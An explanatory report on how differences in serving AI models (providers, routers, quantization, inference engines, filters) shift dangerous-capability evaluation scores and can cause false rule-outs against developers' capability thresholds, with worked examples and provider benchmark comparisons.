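# Capability thresholds and variation in how AI models are served

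## How a model is served and where variation enters

AI developers and governments test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. Many of them set a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines" that call for tighter controls and "red lines" that call for suspending development or release. A verdict is a judgement, based largely on test scores, that a model has or has not reached a threshold. A rule-out is a verdict that the model is below the threshold, usually because its score falls short of a stated mark. Developers rely on verdicts when they make scaling decisions, which are decisions about whether to train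 a model further, release it or hold it back.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that someone has to load onto chips and run before it can be scored. Serving consists of the hardware, software, numerical precision, settings, and request routing used to turn those weights into answers. Changing any of these can change the score, even though the developer trained only one model.

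Suppose a rule-out requires a score below 50% on some test of dangerous skill. An evaluator rents access to the model from one company, measures 46%, and reports the model as below the threshold. The same weights might have scored 54% on another company's servers. A gap of that size is realistic. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial AI services, compared 19 offerings of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition spanned 9.5 points. Some of that range is probably due to chance. The competition has only 30 questions, so each is worth about 3.3 points, and the best and worst of 19 results will be some way apart even if all the services are identical.

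OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is an open-weight model, which means that OpenAI publishes its weights and any company may download them and sell access to the model. Thirteen of the eighteen models that Shanghai AI Lab assessed were open-weight.

### From prompt to score

A test run starts with the harness, a program on the evaluator's side that puts each question into a standard wording (think step by step, then give a letter from A to D) and sends it to the model with some settings. The wording and settings vary between harnesses. Epoch AI, a research group, compared four public harnesses for one science test of 198 questions and found four different wordings and three different default values for temperature, a setting that controls randomness.

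The request then goes to whoever runs the model. This may be the evaluator, using their own machine, but it is often a provider, a company that runs models and sells access to them through an API (an interface for other programs). *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) documents that providers of the same open-weight model can differ in the variant they run, the protocols they support and the context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once). A score therefore applies to an endpoint, which is one model as offered by one provider at one address.

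A router adds another layer by passing each request to one of several providers. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the company by default picks a provider at random for each request, weighting the choice by measures such as price, speed and reliability. A failed request goes to another provider. A single test run can therefore mix answers from several companies unless the evaluator restricts the run to one provider. *Model Providers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes a partial remedy. Inspect labels each test item so that OpenRouter keeps all of that item's turns with one provider, though different items can still go to different providers.

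At the endpoint, software wraps the text in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the instructions, the user's turn and the answer. Developers train a chat model on one template, and using a different one can make its answers worse. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number.

The inference engine, a program such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, then runs the model's weights. It passes the token numbers through the model's layers, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Engines commonly use batching, which processes several users' requests together to keep the chips busy. They also often use quantization, which stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. For example, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits.

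The engine ends up with a raw score *z* for every token in the model's vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of coming next, "B" with a raw score of 2.0 and "C" with 1.9. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 52.5% and 47.5%, and the engine draws one at random with those odds. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are about 55% and 45%. At temperature 0, the engine takes the token with the highest score, which is "B". But "B" leads by only 0.1, so a disturbance in the arithmetic slightly larger than that is enough to change the answer to "C".

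The engine appends the chosen token to the text and computes again for the next one, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single different token near the start can change the rest of the answer, as Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) point out in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. This has many chances to happen in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pape and colleagues allowed them up to 32,768 tokens per answer in their tests, against 2,048 for ordinary models.

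The finished text goes back to the harness, and a grader marks it. For multiple-choice questions, the grader is usually a short script that looks for the letter. For programming tasks, it is a set of tests that the model's code must pass. For open answers, it is often a second AI model, which also runs on servers and adds serving variation of its own. The score is the average mark over all questions. Tests of AI agents repeat the whole exchange between harness and model many times for one task, because each answer may be a command that the harness runs before sending back the output.

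### The four sources of variation

Numerical noise arises inside the engine. Chips round after every step of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers slightly changes the total. That order can depend on the type of chip and the batch size. On a shared endpoint, batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. An evaluator can therefore send the same prompt twice and get different raw scores, even though nobody has changed anything.

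Differences in software and settings are easy to miss. Pape and colleagues traced some of the differences between engines to defaults. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, inserted an extra start-of-text token even in the mode meant to leave prompts unchanged, and it penalised repeated words unless the user turned the penalty off. Evaluators also cannot control some settings. Inspect no longer passes temperature to Anthropic's models because Anthropic's API rejects that setting as of its 21 October 2026 version, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses fixed sampling.

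The provider of a hosted endpoint chooses the model's precision. Quantization rounds the weights, so two endpoints with the same model name may be running different weights. OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts, depending on the method. It lets customers filter providers by precision level, with options from 4 to 32 bits as well as "unknown".

Over time, providers may also update the engine, correct the chat template or lower the precision without changing the address, and sometimes they change the model itself. DeepSeek retired the model name deepseek-v4-flash on 10 September 2026, and the newer V4.1 Flash now answers requests sent under that name. An evaluator who used the old name in August and again in October would have tested two different models. Inspect's documentation records this switch, but a provider may change its engine or precision without telling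 anyone.

### Run-to-run variation and serving shift

Run-to-run variation is the scatter between repeated runs on one unchanged endpoint. It comes from random sampling and from numerical noise, and averaging reduces it. A serving shift is a systematic difference in score between an endpoint and the reference deployment, a copy of the model run as its developer specifies. More runs on the same endpoint do nothing to remove it. In symbols:

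score of one run = reference average + serving shift + random error

With *n* independent runs, the typical size of the random error in the average falls in proportion to 1/√n. The shift stays whole.

Suppose a model would average 52% on the reference deployment, against a mark of 50%. The evaluator's endpoint lowers scores by 5 points, so runs there average 47%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single run has about a 16% chance of landing above the mark. The average of four runs has about a 2% chance, and the average of sixteen has practically none. Averaging more runs reduces the scatter but not the 5-point shift, so it makes the false rule-out look better supported.

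The two kinds of variation are easy to confuse. An engine that handles one request at a time at temperature 0 may return the same answers in every run. With zero scatter, an evaluator might mistake the score for an exact property of the model, but another engine can be just as repeatable with a different score. Routers cause the opposite confusion, since a random choice between providers makes serving shifts look like scatter. If half the requests go to an endpoint with no shift and half to one with a shift of −6 points, the average settles 3 points too low, no matter how many runs the evaluator does.

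*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) divides the variation slightly differently, separating the effect of the engine from the combined effect of sampling noise and default settings. For a verdict, default settings belong with the serving shift, because an engine applies them the same way in every run.

*DiFR* (2025), a method for checking endpoints against a reference deployment, treats divergence as evidence of a different specification. The cause may be heavy quantization or a harmless difference in tokenizer or chat template, so divergence alone does not prove bad service. The reference is a fixed point for comparison and is not guaranteed to give the highest score the weights can reach.

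### Why errors tend to run downward

A serving fault can spoil a correct answer in many ways but can hardly ever create one. When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through a range of providers, some requests were refused because the provider was over capacity, some timed out, and some returned replies that were empty or cut off before the agreed length. One provider did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels of effort. Graders mark an empty or cut-off reply as wrong unless the evaluator catches it first. In that comparison, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times before scoring it as a failure, but it normally clears such errors before publishing benchmark results.

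If one request in ten fails at random and counts as zero, a model that would have scored 54% scores 48.6%, which is below a 50% threshold. Length limits are probably worse than random failures, because they cut off answers to the questions that need the most work, and those may be the questions that matter in a test of dangerous capability.

Content filters, which providers deliberately put in front of a model to block dangerous requests, can also lower a score, because a dangerous-capability test consists largely of such requests. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on biology in April 2026 with the API's biological filter switched off. For one set of agent tests, it reports results both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out, and it separates blocks by the filter from refusals by the model itself. An evaluator with ordinary customer access who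 counted every block as a wrong answer could have recorded a lower score for the same weights.

Evaluators have reasons to use the endpoints where such problems are likely. Those with secret test questions often avoid the developer's own API for fear of leaks and use outside providers that promise not to store data. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* notes that subtle degradation at these providers is hard to detect or rule out completely, and that it would make open models look weaker than they are. Evaluations are also most urgent for new models, which Epoch AI found providers serve noticeably worse than established ones.

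Hosting can also limit how much an evaluator tests. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models.

Faulty serving therefore tends to produce false rule-outs. These are more dangerous than false alarms, which cause expense and delay, because a model that needed stronger safeguards goes without them. A score well above the threshold is good evidence of the ability even if it comes from a poor endpoint, but a score below the threshold is good evidence that the ability is absent only if the model was served properly.

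An endpoint can also score higher than the reference implementation. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores across models and tests, so an endpoint with no fault can score above or below the reference. The reference may contain a bug that another provider has fixed. And if a provider replaces a model with a stronger successor under the old name without announcing it, the score rises and the evaluator wrongly attributes the successor's abilities to the old weights.

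## What a capability threshold decides, and what a verdict must cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists capability thresholds and the safeguards the company intends to have in place when a model reaches them. How much harm a serving error can do depends on how these companies get from a test score to a decision, and in late 2026 they rarely do so directly.

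### From test results to decisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, defines its thresholds in words. The lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher, CB-2, covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Neither threshold includes a score, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic's own experts draft a risk assessment, then the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what happens to the model.

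Crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Early versions of the policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next capability level, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

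OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Early in the assessment, OpenAI compares automated test results with "indicative thresholds" set in advance. Meeting one suggests that a model may have reached a level. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs those results with other evidence and recommends safeguards.

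Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels and places alert thresholds below them. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer examination while it is, in theory, still below the critical level.

### Numerical marks in biology

System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, do include numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, gives levels above which Anthropic considers a result notable. The tests below are relevant to CB-1.

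| Test | Size | Mark | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | one multi-step task | above 0.80 | 0.81 | +0.01 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | one multi-step task | above 0.80 | 0.87 | +0.07 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322 questions | 0.221 | 0.58 | +0.359 |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −9 |

In the long-form tasks, a model must plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. The VCT consists of virology questions that include images, and its mark is the average score of human experts. In the DNA test, the model must design fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening and still assemble into a virus. The mark shown for this test is the lower of two levels of concern. To reach it, the model must satisfy all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method.

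A margin of 0.01 is smaller than many of the differences between endpoints described earlier. An endpoint that lowered the model's score by two points would have put it below the mark on task 1. That would have changed no decision, because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the matching safeguards. On the VCT, the margin is so wide that only a severe fault could erase it. The DNA result is far below its mark, but Anthropic has little confidence in that test because its grader can pass designs that would not work and fail some that would. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

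The VCT results also show how much a change in test software can affect scores. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for CB-1, which is reasonable when every score is more than twice the mark. Chance may also account for part of the change. A shift of 0.03 or 0.04 would matter much more for a model that scored 0.81 against a mark of 0.80.

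Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold, although the model had passed a mark on both automated tests for CB-2. Both tests came from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model predicts how well RNA sequences perform an unknown function and designs better ones. The main mark was the 75th percentile of 57 people recruited from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and Mythos 5.1, given eight attempts, passed it on both prediction and design. In the second, the model predicts which of 1,000 modified protein shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. The mark was the performance of a simple use of a specialised protein model, and Mythos 5.1 beat it by reasoning alone, over eight attempts per condition.

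### How much rests on judgement

Anthropic based that rule-out mainly on the judgments of people who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced original ideas, accepted a user's weak framing of a problem, and presented guesses about doses and yields as established facts. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how much it would help with a catastrophic scenario. Of three chemistry experts, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a 0. Because the panels were so small and divided, the scores are hardly more precise than the verbal assessments.

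Later verdicts can depend on the same judgement. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 ruled out CB-2 largely because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. If the verdict on Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the one on Opus 5.5 probably is too. Anthropic next ruled out CB-2 in November, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that verdict but asked what higher number would have changed it.

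The threshold for automated AI research is even less like a test score. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic will "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without significant AI help, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, the doubled rate is about 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

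In February, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out an earlier form of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By September it had stopped running its automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of the pace of research, most of which it keeps confidential.

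In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic put the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it told investors in an amended prospectus, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Both statements can be true, since the second concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how large a speed-up it expected from them.

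One reason to decide this way is that a benchmark trend shows acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for the trend may act too late. The drawback is that outsiders have little to check. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to the private version of Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, as Zinner reports, the private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 against a mark of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several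 ways. Serving the models better would not have settled the disagreement over whether they had crossed the threshold.

### Where serving can change the verdict

How a model is served usually matters little when a large developer tests its own closed model, because people make the decision and use scores only as advice. The developer also runs its own servers, sees the model at work every day, and often strengthens safeguards before the model reaches a threshold. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 wider biology safeguards than its weaker models while still judging it below CB-2. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level for biology.

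Serving errors can also distort expert judgement. Experts who spend two days questioning a model do so through an endpoint. If that endpoint truncates long answers or runs the weights at low precision, they may conclude that the model is careless, and there will be no measurement from which to trace the cause.

Serving faults matter most when a model is ruled out by a narrow margin. A fault that shifts the score by a few points can reverse that verdict, but it makes no difference to a model 30 points from the threshold. Later sections calculate how wide the margin needs to be. No margin can be calculated if the test is too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it needed harder ones to set that limit, so those results could not support a rule-out even if the model had been served perfectly.

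Open-weight models tested by outsiders are the other exposed case. Outside evaluators have no staff who have used the model for months and no confidential data on the developer's research progress. Their verdict therefore depends more on the score, which often comes from a commercial endpoint they do not control. The British and American institutes had only one benchmark for judging Kimi K3's overall cyber ability. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a developer who finds that a verdict was wrong can add safeguards to an API but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

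### The weights or the product

Before choosing an endpoint, an evaluator has to decide whether the verdict is about the most the weights can do when served faithfully, or about how one deployed product performs, including the effects of its filters, settings and faults. The two verdicts can differ for the same model on the same day.

Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the news site The Decoder noted that this made Fable 5 score slightly below Mythos 5 on some tests. Those scores were accurate for Fable 5 as a product but underestimated what its weights could do.

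A product can change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on biology in July and again in September might have recorded a rise in ability. The likelier cause would be that Fable 5 was now answering harmless requests that the old filter had wrongly caught, but the evaluator might have attributed the rise to new training.

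When the concern is misuse by someone who downloads the weights, the verdict should be about the weights. That person chooses the engine and the precision, can remove any filter, and can retry until the model works, so a low score on a provider's endpoint is weak evidence of what they could achieve. A test at full precision may overstate the current danger from a poorly funded attacker who can only run a heavily compressed copy, but that attacker can rent better hardware, and the weights will still be available when hardware is cheaper. Faithful serving is a minimum for this test, because a capable attacker may also train the model further.

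When the concern is misuse of a closed model through an API, the evaluation should test the product. An attacker has to get past the product's filters, so the test should include them, along with serious attempts to defeat them. OpenAI's framework takes this approach when it assesses how likely severe harm is in deployment, taking safeguards into account. A refusal then counts as a result, but an outage does not, because the attacker can try again the next day. The verdict applies only to the product as it was during the test, and it should cover every route to the model that a customer could buy, including any fast mode.

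By the same reasoning, a verdict on an open-weight model must cover the weights. If twelve companies host the model, an attacker will look for the one with the weakest filter and the best service. An evaluator who tests only one of the twelve hosts cannot rule out the capability for the others.

**A decision to continue training** also calls for a verdict on the weights, because further training starts from them and customer-facing filters do not limit what a developer's own staff and automated agents can do with a model inside the company. Refusals make the weights' capabilities harder to measure, so for several of its biology tests on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. The snapshot still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that it showed some of the model's weaknesses more strongly than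 the final version did, which modestly lowered Anthropic's confidence in the verdict.

Decisions about the pace of progress also require consistent serving across models. If the same serving fault takes four points off every generation's score, the difference between generations stays the same. But if the developer fixes the fault just before testing the newest model, the four points recovered will look like progress.

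The evaluator should also record which weights were tested. For its September observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested a snapshot that its later report calls "Model 3 Early", more than six weeks before the release. Early testing gives a developer time to act on the findings, but they may not hold for the released model.

### When a model must be tested again

Under the frameworks and laws, a change only in how a model is served almost never counts as a reason to test it again. Most of the triggers are new models, elapsed time or large gains in capability.

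Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering its deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it commits to analysing any newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It makes a similar commitment, with a 30-day limit, for internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A new inference engine or a lower precision triggers neither analysis unless it makes the model look like a different one. However, Anthropic must report noteworthy changes in its risk mitigations in the next Risk Report.

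OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering changes in how a model is served. It applies when a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions means that earlier findings no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are releasing the weights, allowing customers to fine-tune the model, and adding significant new features. A serving change that greatly raised the model's abilities could fit that wording, but a routine engine update would not. Google DeepMind tests models at regular intervals and when they show unusual jumps in capability.

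The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further in its safety and security chapter. Developers carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute, user access and inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer). They also have to update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that its safety justification no longer holds, for example because further training, new tools or more inference compute has materially changed its capabilities. The Code does not list a provider's switch from one engine to another, but any serving change that materially raised the model's capabilities would qualify.

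Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the true risk rather than a flaw in the method, so a rule-out obtained on a faulty endpoint would fail this requirement. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and evaluation conditions, which is hard to show if nobody recorded how the model was served. Under the appendix, developers should also match the skill of realistic misusers and the conditions of expected use, which correspond roughly to the two objects of a verdict. A developer who discovers that an old test ran on a broken endpoint therefore has a good reason under the Code to repeat it, even though the model has not changed.

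American state laws leave more to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a published report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so a change in serving counts only if the developer's definition includes it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, though auditing a developer is not the same as retesting its model.

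The duties in California's law fall on companies that train frontier models. A company that only hosts someone else's open weights can lower their precision or replace the inference engine without triggering any of those duties, and the original developer may never find out.

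## Choosing where to run the model: own hardware, a provider or a router

Hosts rarely have to disclose how they run an open-weight model. An evaluator who needs to know can download the weights and run them on chips they own or rent. Otherwise, they can buy access from one provider or send requests through a router. A closed model is available only through the developer's own API or a cloud company that the developer allows to sell it.

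### Control, visibility and cost

| | Own or rented chips | One provider | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | Evaluator chooses, and can check the files | Provider chooses, and may state the precision | Change with the provider unless the evaluator fixes one |
| Engine version | Evaluator chooses | Usually unknown | Usually unknown |
| Settings | All | Those the API accepts | Those that both router and provider pass on |
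| Raw scores for tokens | All | Sometimes a few | Depends on the provider |
| Who sees the test questions | The evaluator | The provider | The router and the provider |
| Closed models | Not possible | Available | Available |

Renting chips gives almost as much control as owning them. The rental company supplies a machine, and the evaluator installs the engine and the weights. The company has little reason to interfere, since it earns the same rent whatever precision the evaluator uses.

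The main obstacle is size. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and the providers that sell them. At 8 bits each, the weights alone fill 753 gigabytes. Artificial Analysis runs its own copies of several such models, and its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the equipment. GLM-5.3 runs on eight Nvidia B200 chips and Kimi K3 on eight of the newer B300s. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights at 16 bits each, runs on sixteen GB200 chips.

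An evaluator with full control over a deployment can still set it up incorrectly. To run Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis used a development build of the SGLang engine and a separate correction to the code that reads the model's tool calls (its requests to run a program or look something up). An evaluator who missed that correction would have had a faulty deployment.

Rented chips also cost money while idle, so they suit a large batch of questions better than an afternoon of adjusting prompts. Providers charge by the token, and their prices vary widely. Artificial Analysis estimates the cost of running one task from its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, on each endpoint. In late November 2026, the estimates for gpt-oss-120b ranged from 7 to 76 cents, so a thousand tasks would cost between about $73 and $760. For GLM-5.3, they ranged from 45 cents to $34.52. Price also limits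 how many times a test can be repeated. When Epoch AI compared endpoints, it averaged only four runs per provider, although 8 to 32 would be usual for that test.

Providers differ in what they let an evaluator see through an API. *Cherry-pick Override*, a 2026 study of language models as judges of evidence, needed the probabilities behind gpt-oss-120b's answers. The provider used for its main results did not supply them, so that part of the study had to run on a different provider's servers. Evaluators who have a copy of the weights can use it to check the endpoints they rent, as *DiFR* did for five public endpoints of the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

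A router is the most convenient option, because one account gives access to dozens of providers. It can also be cheaper and faster. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* estimates that routing would have cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8% in late 2025, compared with buying from the model's developer, and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. But the paper assumes that any provider with a suitable interface and context window is an acceptable substitute. It does not test whether the cheaper or faster provider gives equally good answers, which an evaluator would need to know.

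Routers can also change a request before passing it on. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, describes a request sent to GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter in June 2026 with a temperature of 1.5, which that model does not support. OpenRouter adjusted the setting without reporting an error, so an evaluator's log would have shown a temperature that the model never used. Similar problems can occur with direct access. According to DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, the API accepts a temperature setting and ignores it.

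Using a router lets more parties see the questions. OpenRouter's default privacy setting allows providers that collect data, so an evaluator with secret test questions has to change it before sending the first request.

### gpt-oss-120b in August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Within days, Artificial Analysis had tested it on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition through eleven providers, running the test 32 times on each with reasoning effort set to "high". *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six providers reached 93.3% (28 of the 30 questions), followed by Parasail at 90.0%, Groq at 86.7%, Amazon at 83.3%, Microsoft Azure at 80.0% and CompactifAI at 36.7% (11 questions).

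With 32 runs per provider, chance should move a median by only a point or two, too little to explain Azure's 13-point deficit. Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of the vLLM engine that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at "medium". CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models that are cheaper and faster to run. The company advertised that they would retain the original accuracy, but compression is the likely reason for its score.

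By 20 August, Azure and Groq had both risen to 93.3%, Parasail had stayed at 90.0%, and Amazon had fallen to 80.0%. The chart now included Google Vertex, at 83.3%, and no longer included CompactifAI.

An evaluator who chose Azure in the first week would have measured the model at medium effort and reported the result as high effort. The replies would have looked normal, apart from somewhat shorter reasoning. A week later, the same evaluator using the same prompts and address would have found four more correct answers out of 30.

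Epoch AI later compared 15 providers of a newer model, GLM-4.6, on the science test GPQA Diamond and found a much wider range of scores. Together and Fireworks scored around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A good part of that gap reflects failed requests counted as wrong answers rather than how well the model reasoned.

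The channel mattered as well as the company. Fireworks scored around 80% when Epoch AI used its API directly, but it was among the providers that returned rate-limit errors and empty or cut-off replies when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter. (OpenRouter paid for the credits that Epoch AI used on its platform.)

A good score on one test also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Cerebras and Novita both scored 93.3% in the AIME comparison, but Epoch AI had to leave them out of its GPQA Diamond results for gpt-oss-120b because the model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some answers and both providers had lower limits.

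### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

The most systematic comparison now available is the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 4 August 2026. It scores each endpoint against a reference deployment that Artificial Analysis runs itself. There are three tests, weighted towards difficult questions:

- 500 tool-calling tasks, run three times
- 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, run ten times
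- 25 questions that each require reading about 100,000 tokens of documents, originally run ten times and now 25 times

For each test, Artificial Analysis divides the endpoint's score by the reference score. The index is the average of the three ratios:

index = 100 × (tool-calling ratio + reasoning ratio + long-document ratio) / 3

An endpoint at 100% matches the reference. Each result has a 95% confidence interval that combines the uncertainty from the endpoint's and the reference's runs. If the interval includes 100%, Artificial Analysis treats the endpoint as equivalent to the reference.

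An average of ratios can hide a serious fault in one area. At launch, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling against 37% for the reference, a ratio of 59%, because providers differ in how they read and format tool calls. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would still be about 86%, which looks like a mild loss. The 59% is the relevant figure for a test of hacking ability, because the model does everything in that test through tool calls.

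Token limits were the main problem for GLM-5.2. The endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the reference score or less on Humanity's Last Exam, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it. The weakest endpoints tended to produce roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. An evaluator can check for this without access to the provider's servers if they know how long the answers should be.

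The table below shows the two AIME rounds of August 2025 and two snapshots of the index. The August 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, a German edition of its provider page. The November figures and costs come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Provider | AIME, mid-August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Index, August 2026 | Index, November 2026 | Cost per task, November 2026 |
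|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 101% | 104% | $0.35 |
| Nebius | 93.3% | 93.3% | 97% | 102% | $0.35 |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 97% | 98% | $0.09 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 93% | 97% | $0.35 |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 98% | 97% | $0.17 |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91% | 93% | $0.12 |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 87% | 92% | $0.76 |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 86% | 90% | $0.32 |
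| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | – | 81% | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% | 72% | 78% | $0.21 |

The AIME columns give raw scores and the index columns give percentages of the reference, so only the rankings are comparable. A provider's reputation from 2025 would have been a poor guide to 2026. Amazon had the lowest median on the corrected AIME chart and now has the highest index, while Together AI fell in the rankings. Google Vertex has been near the bottom throughout.

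Of the twelve providers in both 2026 snapshots, eleven scored higher in November than in August, and the average gain across all twelve was just under 3 points. Eleven companies are unlikely to have improved their service at the same time. Between the snapshots, Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two of the 25 long-document questions and changed the AI model that grades them, so part of the rise probably comes from these changes to the test.

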